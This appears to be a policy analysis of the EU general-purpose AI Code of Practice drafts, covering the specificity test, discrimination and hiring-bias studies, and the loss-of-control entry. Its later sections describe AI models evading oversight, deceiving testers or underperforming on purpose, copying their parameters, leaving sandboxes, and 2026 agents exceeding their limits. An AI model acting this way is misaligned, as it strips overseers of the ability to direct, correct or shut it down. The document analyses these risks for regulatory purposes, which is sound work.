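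They justified the figure by calling specificity "the core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk. A risk has to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and only a few companies build such models at any time. The chairs feared that the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon cover far more companies, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, to set up a quick way for providers to contest their classification, and to explore measures other than computation. They also wanted the Commission's enforcement priorities to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

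The last request limits which risks a covered provider must assess, whereas the others limit which providers are covered. The argument for a small group of providers does not need the words "specific to", because Article 51 already classifies models by how they compare with the most advanced ones. Someone can therefore agree with the chairs about the five to fifteen providers and disagree with them about the list of risks. If anything, the small number weakens the case for a short list, because a few frontier companies can more easily afford to assess additional risks than hundreds of smaller ones could.

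### What the Commission's guidelines settled

The AI Office had suggested in the second draft that the lists and some of the criteria might move to its own guidelines, so that systemic risk would mean the same for every provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out on 18 July, eight days after the final text, but contain neither a list of systemic risks nor criteria for identifying them. They explain which models and companies the rules cover, when open-source models are exempt, and how the Commission will enforce the duties.

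The Commission's guidelines use the disputed phrase to decide which models count as having systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model has no systemic risks because it lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission accepts this reasoning "because systemic risks are 'specific to high-impact capabilities'". The provider has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results and the model's size and training data. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

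The guidelines support the chairs on one point. For a model that enters the class through the threshold, the Commission treats frontier capabilities as a necessary condition of any systemic risk, so wide use alone would not be enough. The guidelines leave open whether every systemic risk of a frontier model must come from the capabilities that put it at the frontier. The introduction describes systemic risks as specific to "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", without mentioning capabilities. A model-wide bias could fit that description more easily than the Act's definition. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a short notice published the same day, counts risks to fundamental rights among systemic risks.

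The chairs got a procedure for contesting classification, but not the statement on risks they had requested. The uniform reading the AI Office had called for now exists for models but not for risks. Signatories have four named risks, a set of characteristics and a search procedure, while companies that have not signed have only the Act's definition and recitals. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. If the Commission adds a list of risks in a later version, the list will also affect signatories, because they have agreed to interpret the Code in line with the AI Office's guidance.

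### Cause and effect

A week after the third draft, the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, criticised the chairs' reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It called the reading a "narrow interpretation" that requires high-impact capabilities to cause each risk. Harms to fundamental rights would then be excluded unless they came from whatever makes the most advanced models better than the rest. CDT proposed judging a risk by the scale of its impact instead, because companies build many products on the most advanced models, which can therefore greatly amplify existing harms.

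CDT objected that this tests for systemic risk twice, first for the model and then for each of its risks, even though the model's classification already indicates that a high impact is likely. It cited recital 111, under which the thresholds for classifying models should be strong predictors of their systemic risk. But the second test is in the Act itself. Article 3(65) defines which risks are systemic, and its words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" would be redundant if every serious risk of a classified model were systemic. Recital 111 is about identifying models, and a threshold can predict systemic risk well without all of a model's risks being systemic.

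The phrase "due to their reach" does not justify CDT's proposal either. Reach is only one of the two ways a risk can affect the Union market, and specificity is a separate condition that applies to both. The structure of the sentence leaves little room for doubt that the chairs are right about this.

CDT's better argument rests on recital 110, where the legislators wrote that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. As Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) noted, the recital refers to "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and its broad examples include discriminatory content. A recital cannot remove a condition from an article, but it is good evidence of which risks the legislators thought would meet the condition. If "specific to" excluded every harm that a weaker model can also cause,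 most of the recital's examples would not qualify, including disinformation and help with finding software vulnerabilities.

The four listed risks would also be hard to justify under so strict a test. Criminals ran large frauds and cyberattacks before advanced AI models existed, and weaker models can assist with both. The chairs describe these risks in comparative terms, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or "significantly enhancing" the means of persuasion. In practice, they therefore applied a looser test, which a risk passes if advanced capabilities make the danger markedly greater. Whether discrimination passes this test is a factual question, and the chairs did not publish the facts they used to answer it.

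Article 51 also counts against the strictest reading. It allows the Commission to classify a model as having systemic risk because its impact, rather than its capabilities, is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. The Commission could do this to a moderately capable model that thousands of European companies depend on. If only frontier capabilities could give rise to systemic risk, the provider would then have to assess risks that its model could not have. The legislators probably did not want that result.

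As evidence that discrimination can pass the test, CDT cited research finding that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English even as they understood the dialect better. This is the right kind of evidence because it links the harm to increasing model size. However, it supports only the looser test, because a prejudice that increases with scale is also present to some degree in smaller models. A provider would also need to know whether the increase continues at the frontier, since a larger model is not necessarily one of the most advanced.

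The brief's other arguments are weaker. CDT pointed out that providers must report serious incidents that infringe fundamental rights, and that the Commission may write its own rules if technical standards neglect those rights. Both provisions show that the legislators cared about fundamental rights in this area, but neither helps determine which risks are specific to advanced capabilities. CDT also called the Code an international outlier because the International AI Safety Report of 2025 treats privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks. But that report doesn't use "systemic" in the Act's sense. It uses the word as a heading for the broad social effects of widespread AI use, such as effects on jobs. CDT was also wrong that the third draft omitted environmental risk altogether, because the environment was on the secondary list.

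Under a reading that fits both the article and the recital, a risk would qualify if frontier capabilities make it substantially greater, including by leading to wider use. Employers do not let a model read every job application if it cannot understand a CV. If they let one that can do so, a bias in that model affects far more people than the same bias in a weaker one, partly because of the model's capabilities. This reading would still exclude harms that come equally from any chatbot, such as an occasional insult.

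Whichever reading applies, the test becomes harder to pass as other models catch up. If only the best models can help an amateur plan a certain attack, the risk is specific to them. Two years later, ordinary models may offer the same help, and the risk is no longer specific in the strict sense, although more people can cause the harm. Even on the looser test, it counts only for the extra danger that the newest models add. The chairs exempted the four listed risks from the test, so signatories must assess them regardless. But an unlisted risk that a signatory identified in 2025 could no longer qualify in 2027.

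CDT also argued that the condition in the third draft "actively dissuades" providers from assessing risks to fundamental rights, and that outside assessors had no duty to look for risks a provider had wrongly left out. The final text requires a wider search for risks, but independent evaluators still test only for those the signatory has identified.

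## Large-scale discrimination

Discrimination is the only entry that the chairs moved from the main list to the secondary list. They gave two reasons for shortening the main list: they wanted to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and other laws deal better with some of the dropped risks. Whether the first reason applies to discrimination depends partly on evidence about how bias in general-purpose models behaves. Whether the second applies depends on what those laws require and from whom.

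### The wording from November 2024 to July 2025

| Text | Place of the entry | Wording of the entry | Related wording elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Main list | "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies" | "Bias" as a risk source |
| Second draft | Main list | "Risks from model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination", with two examples and two exclusions | "Discriminatory bias" as a risk source; harm from "model malfunction or bias" on the secondary list |
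| Third draft | Secondary list | "Risk to non-discrimination" | "Discriminatory bias" as a risk source; exploitation of people based on protected characteristics, within manipulation |
| Final text | Examples for the compulsory search | "Non-discrimination" | The same two mentions, and a new risk source on infringing fundamental rights |

The entry in the European Commission's first draft was a single line. The chairs took the words "individuals, communities, or societies" from recital 110, which refers to "harmful bias and discrimination", but they left out harmful bias and included only illegal discrimination. Under EU equality law, this includes indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, so a hiring tool can discriminate illegally without anyone intending it. But the entry did not cover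 a model that regularly describes nurses as women and engineers as men, unless this led to treatment that the law forbids.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* put "illegal" in the entry's title and limited the risk to discrimination caused by "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies. Its two examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the use of a model to build other products, "potentially transferring illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems". The second example matches the Act's condition that a systemic risk can propagate along the value chain.

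Two notes then limited the entry. One excluded the lawful exercise of freedom of expression and information, or of freedom of the arts and sciences. This probably changed little, since lawful speech is not illegal discrimination anyway, but it may have reassured people who feared that providers would suppress unpopular opinions.

The other note, which mattered more, excluded "the intentional misuse of models". The chairs attached no such exclusion to any other main entry, and the entries on weapons and cyberattacks are largely about misuse. A housing company could, for example, instruct a model to infer applicants' religion or origin from their letters and reject some of them. A more capable model would probably draw such inferences better, so there is a fairly strong case that this kind of discrimination is specific to advanced capabilities. The chairs excluded it but kept unintended bias,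 which also occurs in much simpler software. The exclusion, which they did not explain, left the entry with the cases least likely to pass the test that they applied more strictly three months later.

The third draft reduced the entry to "risk to non-discrimination", one of several examples of risks to fundamental rights on the secondary list. This wording is broader than December's because it no longer requires the discrimination to be illegal or unintended. But signatories had to assess the risk only if it met the conditions for unlisted risks.

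The final *Code of Practice* includes non-discrimination among the examples that signatories draw on when searching for risks. The chairs also added a new source of risk, "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The third draft had listed discriminatory bias only as a tendency, while the definition of systemic risk concerns capabilities. The chairs gave no examples of such capabilities, but a signatory that finds its model unusually good at inferring a person's ethnicity or sexual orientation from ordinary text can now list that finding under this entry.

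One form of discrimination also remains in the main list. The entry on harmful manipulation mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics", such as a fraud that targets elderly migrants in their first language, and every signatory has to assess this risk. A biased CV ranking is different because the software influences the employer's view of the applicant but does not manipulate the applicant.

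### The argument that other laws deal with it better

The chairs gave their second reason in the note under the main list in the European Commission's third draft. They "strongly emphasised" that they considered some of the dropped risks serious, but found them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They did not say which risks they meant, though discrimination must be among them, or which law addressed which risk.

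Neither the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) nor the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks makes an exception for risks that other laws already cover. The chairs' reason is an argument about priorities, which they could reasonably make because a voluntary code does not have to repeat the whole of EU law.

The chairs did not apply this reason evenly, however. Article 5 of the AI Act already prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause significant harm, and in the same draft the chairs told signatories to use the Commission's guidelines on that prohibition to judge when a risk of harmful manipulation exists. Manipulation still stayed on the main list. So did cyberattacks, which are crimes in every Member State. The existence of another law was evidently not enough to remove a risk. The reason holds for discrimination only if the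 other laws address the causes of the harm at least as well as the Code would have.

### The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product with a purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Systems used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and several other fields are "high-risk" under the Act. The rules for these systems contain the Act's most detailed provisions on bias and are the strongest support for the chairs' argument.

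Under Article 10, a provider that trains a model to develop a high-risk system must examine its data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Other articles require it to manage risks to fundamental rights, keep technical documentation and build the system so that people can oversee it. Companies that use such systems also have duties, and some users, such as public bodies and lenders, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. Most private employers do not have to make that assessment.

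These rules are in some ways better suited than the Code to addressing discrimination in hiring. The company that builds a recruitment tool knows which jobs it is for and what kinds of people apply, and can compare the tool's decisions with those of human recruiters. The rules also apply to every provider of such a tool, including the many that build on models not classed as posing systemic risk.

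But the duties fall on the provider of the system. A model developer has these duties if it sells its own recruitment tool, and the AI Office then supervises both the tool and the model. Article 10 places no duty on a developer that only supplies the model to another company. That company will often have no access to the model's training data, which may be the source of the bias.

Three provisions partly bridge this gap:

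- Under Article 53, model developers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Signatories promise to answer requests for further information within 14 days, save in exceptional circumstances.
- Annex XI requires developers to document, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases in their training data. The AI Office receives this on request.
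- Article 25(4), as the European Union amended it in July 2026, requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption does not extend to general-purpose models.

All three provisions concern information and assistance, and none requires a developer to reduce a bias that it finds. A developer that has never tested its model for bias in hiring has little to pass on, and Annex XI, which is qualified by the words "where applicable", does not require it to start testing. A company that builds recruitment software could insist on test results in its written agreement, but a small firm has little bargaining power with the developer of a leading model.

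### The postponement to December 2027

When the chairs published the third draft, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, four months after the final Code, the Commission proposed postponing them. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys, it is 2 August 2028. The legislators explained in recital 2 of the European Union's regulation that the technical standards providers were to rely on were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The legislators left model developers' duties unchanged.

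Developers' duties on systemic risk began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the high-risk rules would have followed twelve months later, but the gap is now 28 months. As of December 2026, the Code does not require signatories to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, and the rules that the chairs thought better suited to discrimination do not yet bind the companies that sell recruitment software.

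Older products may also be exempt for longer. According to Cooley, a company that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without the additional obligations, unless its design changes significantly, in which case the full duties apply. Software companies often update their products, so many tools will probably lose this exemption in time, but providers have a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

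Some of the Act's rules on systems already apply. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain forms of social scoring and the use of biometric data, such as facial images, to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation. These bans cover severe forms of discrimination, but not a text model that ranks CVs unfairly.

In March 2025 the chairs could not have known that the high-risk rules would be postponed, so the postponement does not show that their judgement was careless. But until the rules apply, it weakens the reason for the shorter list. Neither the chairs nor the Commission tied that list to the date of the high-risk rules, so the delay did not change the Code.

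### Data protection law

The GDPR has applied since 2018 to anyone who decides why and how to process personal data. It requires these "controllers" to process data fairly, restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, and gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Recital 71 states that controllers should prevent discriminatory effects when they profile people.

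These rules are useful to a rejected applicant. In a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers, even if a recruiter formally makes the final decision.

Under the GDPR, a model developer is usually the controller for the personal data in its training set. But when an employer sends CVs to the model, the employer normally decides the purpose, and the developer usually processes the data on its behalf. The developer's GDPR duties therefore mainly concern how it collected and used the training data. A developer could comply with these duties and still release a model that ranks women's CVs differently from men's, because the GDPR sets no standard for how a model treats groups on average.

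Data protection law has made it harder to find bias. A company checking whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR generally forbids it to process without a specific legal ground. The AI Act originally gave such a ground only to providers of high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on the proposed amendments to the Act in January 2026. They recommended that any extension of this ground remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

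In 2026 the European Union adopted a version with that limit. The new Article 4a lets providers of other systems and of models process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The legislators acknowledged in recital 9 that harmful biases can arise in models as well as in high-risk systems, but added that the extension "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

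### The platform laws and equality law

The Digital Services Act governs online intermediaries. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the systemic risks that arise from their services, including negative effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must also take reasonable measures to reduce these risks. Independent auditors check their compliance.

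Of the laws the chairs named, the Digital Services Act is the closest to the duty they removed, since it requires a large company to look for discrimination across its whole service. But it applies to the platform, not to the model as such. A social network has to consider whether its recommendations or advertisements disadvantage a group, including when it runs them on a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow for the possibility that an AI system could itself qualify as a very large platform or search engine, and the operator of a popular chatbot could then have to assess discrimination in that chatbot. If the operator also sold its model to recruitment firms, the assessment would not cover those sales.

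The Digital Markets Act is harder to connect with discrimination against people. It regulates "gatekeepers", the largest digital companies through which businesses reach their customers. The Act requires them, for example, to rank other companies' products on fair and non-discriminatory conditions and not to favour their own. It protects businesses from unequal treatment but contains no general duty concerning sex, ethnicity, disability or religion. The chairs may have had another risk in mind when they named the Act, such as the dependence of many services on a small number of models, which was on the secondary list in December.

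They did not name the laws that forbid discrimination most directly. EU directives prohibit unequal treatment at work based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and some also cover goods and services. The directives apply whatever technology an employer uses. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

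Even so, someone must first suspect discrimination. An applicant sees one rejection and cannot see how the others were ranked. If hundreds of employers use the same biased model, each may be liable for its own decisions without any court or employer examining the model. These directives seldom give the applicant a claim against the model's developer, because the developer normally makes no decision about the applicant.

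| Law | Who must act on bias | What it requires of a company that only supplies the model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and some users of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Information and assistance |
| GDPR | Whoever decides on the processing of personal data | Lawful and fair processing of its training data |
| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Nothing |
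| Digital Markets Act | Gatekeepers, towards business users | Nothing on discrimination between people |
| Equality directives | Employers and some providers of goods and services | Normally nothing |

The laws give victims considerable protection, and the chairs were right in March 2025 that discrimination was already more regulated than, for example, loss of control over a model. But none of the laws requires the supplier of a general-purpose model to test it for discrimination before release and reduce any it finds. The first two drafts would have required this. The second reason is therefore sound for discrimination in particular products, once the high-risk rules apply, but weak for a bias that many products inherit from one model.

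### What studies of hiring found

Researchers have tested general-purpose models on hiring more than on most other decisions, because the experiment is simple. They give a model CVs that differ only in signals of the applicant's sex or race, such as the name, and compare the results.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned social identities to about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs and had five models score them. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Llama 3 70B from Meta. They scored female candidates higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower than comparable candidates. The researchers estimated that these gaps could change the probability of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

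That is a small effect on one applicant, but it can still harm many people. If a group made a million applications through tools with a gap of 2 percentage points, it would receive 20,000 fewer positive decisions than with equal treatment. This example is hypothetical and does not estimate actual use.

David Rozado (2025) tested more models in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*. Each of 22 models received a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and chose the better candidate. Rozado presented each pair twice with the names swapped, so that differences between the CVs could not explain the result. Across 70 professions the models chose the woman in about 57 percent of cases, and every model chose women more often than men. When the models rated CVs one at a time, the difference almost disappeared. Most models also tended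 to prefer whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

Earlier work had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove bias from models' hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added details to the prompts that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Differences in interview rates then reached 12 percent, despite the instructions against bias. Where a difference appeared, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

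The two studies that examined race found opposite effects, and both used categories typical of American research, so they do not show how the models treat a Turkish name in Germany or a North African name in France. The direction of the bias matters less legally, because EU law protects men as well as women and does not limit protection to minorities. But a provider needs to know which group a bias disadvantages to correct it, and results from one set of prompts may not hold for another.

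Karvonen and Marks' results are relevant to who should address the bias. It appeared only when the employer's details were included, so a developer that tests the model without them could miss it. That supports the chairs' view that such tests fit better in the rules on systems. But instructions of the kind an employer can write did not reliably remove the bias. The researchers did reduce it by identifying and neutralising the model's internal signals for race and gender, which usually brought the gap below 1 percent and always below 2.5 percent. This method requires access to the model's internal workings, which an employer renting a closed model does not have, so with a closed model only the developer could apply it.

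### Capability or reach

The test of specificity depends mainly on whether this bias gets worse in more capable models. The hiring studies show little sign that it does. Rozado found that larger models were not less biased than smaller ones, and that models that reason at length before answering showed no measurable difference. The study by An and colleagues covered five models, which is too few to establish a trend. The research on dialect prejudice that CDT cited did find that bias increased with model size, so the answer may depend on the kind of bias. All the models in the three hiring studies have since been superseded, and there could be a trend among their successors even if there was none in 2025.

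This evidence gives a provider fair grounds to conclude that hiring bias is not specific to its model's capabilities, at least on the strict reading. For that kind of discrimination, the chairs' first reason is stronger than their second. None of these experiments tested the case the chairs had excluded in December, in which someone deliberately uses a capable model to identify and disadvantage a group.

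A given bias does more harm the more widely a model is used, because it affects more people. Harm can also increase when models share a bias, and Rozado found that all 22 models leaned in the same direction. An applicant who lost out at one company might do better at the next if the employers' tools had unrelated errors, but if most tools share a bias, the applicant faces it at most companies, even when they use different suppliers. Testing one model at a time would not measure this effect.

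A signatory that wanted to assess discrimination could cite a model's numbers of business users and end-users, which the final text lists among the sources of risk, but these numbers alone do not meet the essential test. To argue that advanced capabilities lead to wider use, a provider would need to know how many employers use the most advanced models for hiring, and whether they would otherwise have used weaker ones. The three studies measured how models make decisions, not how widely employers use them.

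## Loss of control and automated AI research

The main list also became shorter because the chairs merged two entries. In November 2024 they listed loss of control over AI models separately from the use of models to automate AI research. They combined the two in December and kept them together in every later version. Critics called loss of control speculative and asked the chairs to give it less weight. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) had acted outside their limits. Neither side had such evidence during the drafting.

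### From two entries to one

In the first draft, the chairs described loss of control in a single line, as "issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models", without defining control or naming a harm. In the entry on automated research, they wrote that models that do AI research could "greatly increase the pace of AI development", which might lead to unpredictable new models with systemic risk. A company would have had to assess this danger even if its models obeyed every instruction, since an obedient model can also speed up research.

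The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* put loss of control and automated AI research under a new heading, "loss of human oversight". The entry now named the harm, saying that models people cannot oversee and control might threaten public safety or cause other systemic risks. It listed automated research as an example, next to behaviour such as evading oversight. The chairs wrote in a note that "model capabilities are not risks in themselves" but that signatories should consider them when analysing risks, so they added automated AI research to the capabilities that can be sources of risk. They gave no other reason for the merger.

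The distinction is sound and consistent with how the chairs handled other subjects. For example, they treated skill at finding software vulnerabilities as a source of risk and a large cyberattack as the risk itself. Faster research would likewise cause harm only through its results, such as a dangerous model that no one had time to test. But the chairs could have reclassified automated research as a source without tying it to one risk, and the main list has no other entry where signatories would assess it by name.

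The new heading was less successful because the same draft treated the "level of human oversight" as a source of risk, evading oversight as an example of the risk, and losing oversight as the risk itself. Readers could also have thought the entry was about companies that supervise their products badly. In the European Commission's third draft, the chairs restored the name "loss of control" and said that stakeholders had found it clearer.

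The chairs also listed what the entry covered. Some items were model abilities, such as acting autonomously, copying or improving itself, and "self-reasoning", which includes recognising that someone is testing it. Others were behaviours, such as departing from what people intend, escaping their supervision, deceiving them and resisting their attempts to change its goals. The chairs' glossary definition of deception includes deliberately performing worse in a test. According to the chairs, loss of control could begin with a technical failure, an unintended tendency, or a person who modifies a model or tries to bypass its safeguards.

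In the March draft, the chairs wrote that the risk "includes model capabilities and propensities", although they had explained in December that capabilities are not risks. They corrected this in the final *Code of Practice*, where loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The final text treats capabilities and propensities as sources from which such risks "may emerge", and the chairs added power-seeking and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" to these sources.

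The chairs joined the three abilities in the final definition with "or", so losing any one is enough. For example, the definition can cover a company that can still shut a model down but can no longer direct it. Because of the word "reliably", it also covers a model that follows instructions only most of the time. The chairs dropped the March draft's reference to "large-scale safety or security threats", so the entry no longer sets its own threshold of harm, although signatories must still estimate how severe the risk is.

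### What the merger changed for automated research

Suppose a provider lets a new model design and run most of the experiments for its successor. Engineers approve each experiment and the model does what they ask, but the provider now finishes a better model every two months instead of every six. The first draft would have required the provider to treat this acceleration as a systemic risk and work out how it could cause harm, for instance by outpacing safety testing.

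Under the final text, the provider considers whether the model's ability to do AI research could leave people unable to direct, modify or shut down a model. If engineers remain in charge, the provider can reasonably conclude that this risk is small, and it then does not need to assess the acceleration of AI research separately.

Two other parts of the final text could still cover automated AI research. The chairs kept "capabilities to automate AI research and development" on the general list of risk sources, so a signatory should consider whether faster research would, for example, improve its models' skill at cyberattacks sooner than planned. Concentration of power, one of the examples signatories draw on when they search for further risks, would apply to a company that used automated research to get far ahead of everyone else. That risk would probably pass the specificity test more easily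 than discrimination would, because weak models cannot do much AI research, but the signatory would have to raise it on its own initiative.

*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a reason to regret the loss of the separate entry. It describes increasingly automated AI research as "a potential source of major strategic surprise". In the most worrying scenarios, research accelerates dramatically and the resulting systems pose extreme risks. The workshop's experts disagreed about how likely these scenarios are and how large the effect of automation will be. But companies were already using AI to speed up their research, often with new models they had not yet released.

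Another, more practical argument for the merger is that a provider can make a model less dangerous by adding safeguards, but the main remedy for development that is too fast is to slow down, and one company cannot slow down its competitors. The chairs could still have required providers to assess this risk, since they accepted in December that providers might be able to assess some risks without being able to reduce them.

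### The objections of 2024 and 2025

Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published *EU AI Act: Systemic Risks in the First CoP Draft Comments* (2024) a week before the second draft. In it, Hugging Face called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". A threat model is an account of what could cause a harm and by what steps. Hugging Face also argued that automated AI research was not a risk or even a hazard, and at best a factor that could contribute to other risks. The chairs adopted nearly the same position in December. Hugging Face had already submitted the comments on which the post was based, so it may have influenced the chairs, but they did not attribute the change to anyone.

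More broadly, Hugging Face thought the chairs had chosen these risks partly because large developers would accept them. Several of those companies had already published safety frameworks on the same subjects. Hugging Face expected more harm from companies that deploy immature products on a huge scale without bad intent. It proposed three other categories, none of them loss of control: inappropriate use of AI in critical settings, information security problems that come with scale, and a drastic increase in abuse.

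CDT Europe raised a similar objection in its *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024). It found loss of control "quite fuzzily conceptualised" and without clear evidence of severe risk, and feared that work on it would take resources from better-documented harms such as discrimination. It also asked the chairs to order the list from least to most speculative risk, or to make clear that the order was random. The chairs did neither, and in the final text they moved loss of control from last place to second.

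Hugging Face returned to the subject in *EU AI Act: Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025). It began by criticising the chairs for enshrining "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk", but did not name them. It then accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable and objected to the other three entries. Loss of control is almost certainly one of the two, since Hugging Face described it as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. The other is more likely to be harmful manipulation than weapons, because Hugging Face objected to the definition of manipulation as well as to the evidence, whereas its objection on weapons was mainly that current models posed no immediate biological risk.

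Hugging Face objected to all three entries, arguing that developers could not show they had done proper work on a risk without a scientific consensus on how to assess it. It said a rich company could produce test results that were "somewhat thematically related" to loss of control, while small, open developers relied on shared methods that did not exist. The chairs had offered reassurance that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, but Hugging Face replied that small teams were increasingly building systems with state-of-the-art performance. It also distrusted the research the chairs had cited on loss of control, because most of it came from companies whose success depends on how capable their models seem, and because it thought the research described the models in overly human terms.

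Hugging Face asked the chairs to at least move the three entries to the secondary list until the Code's next review, in two years.

The complaint about the definition was fair in November 2024, when the entry was one line long. The final definition largely resolves it, because a tester can check whether a model obeys a correction or a command to stop. The complaint about a missing threat model is still partly valid, because the chairs listed possible causes but left each signatory to write its own scenarios. Companies therefore still decide which forms of loss of control they examine.

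### The case for keeping the entry

The strongest legal argument for including loss of control comes from recital 110 of the AI Act, where the legislators listed "unintended issues of control" among the risks that international approaches had identified. The Commission repeated the example on the day the first draft appeared, in questions and answers republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), which named "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models" as one way systemic risk can arise.

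Loss of control also fits the requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A model must be able to plan, use software and recognise when someone is watching before it can hide its behaviour from its developer or copy itself to another computer, so people did not have to worry that simple chatbots would do these things or resist correction.

Under the Act, severity counts as well as probability, so thin evidence alone does not exclude a risk. But evidence matters when companies decide how much effort to spend on each risk, and CDT Europe was right that in 2024 the evidence of discrimination was much stronger.

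### The agent incidents of 2026

The 2026 disclosures came from the developers themselves. An agent that goes beyond its limits falls within the final definition of loss of control, because the company that set those limits could not rely on the agent to observe them. The chairs defined the risk by what people can no longer do, so the definition applies whether an agent has aims of its own or only pursues its task too stubbornly, though the cause matters for choosing a remedy.

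Hugging Face's comparison with science fiction has therefore not held up. Its suspicion of company research is also less justified here, because a developer gains less from admitting a failure of control than from publishing a test that makes its model look capable.

Individual incidents cannot show how often agents misbehave, because they leave out the tasks that agents carried out without trouble. An agent that exceeds its limits also shows a weakness in people's ability to direct a model, not necessarily in their ability to shut it down. Such incidents make the severe scenarios more plausible, because an agent that ignores one restriction may ignore others, but they do not measure how likely those scenarios are.

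The disclosures are also relevant to Hugging Face's minimum request, which was to move loss of control to the secondary list until the next review. If the chairs had done so, signatories would not automatically have had to assess it in 2026.

Automated research could make such failures more serious. Agents that do a developer's technical work may gain access to the systems that monitor them, so giving them more of that work can weaken oversight. This is a good reason to connect automated research with loss of control, as the chairs did, but it does not cover the danger of faster AI development, which they had listed separately in November 2024.

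### Internal testing and the research exemption

The final *Code of Practice* counts AI models among possible "insider threats", together with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Signatories must protect against models that copy out their own parameters or sabotage the company's work, and the measures include sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running a model. The chairs designed these measures mainly to keep the model's parameters from leaving the company. In assessing loss of control, signatories must also consider a different failure, in which an agent leaves its sandbox to attack someone else's website.

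The chairs also foresaw that a model might mislead its testers. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce that danger, and must test the model with tools like those it is likely to have in use. Where appropriate, testers also get access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. These rules partly address Hugging Face's complaint that companies could pass off loosely related results as an assessment, but they do not specify which scenarios companies must test.

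A provider could argue that the Act does not cover its internal tests, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The Commission answered this argument in general terms in November 2024, in a text republished by IEU Monitoring. It pointed out that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if the duty began only at release. The exemption also cannot cover tests of a model already on the market.

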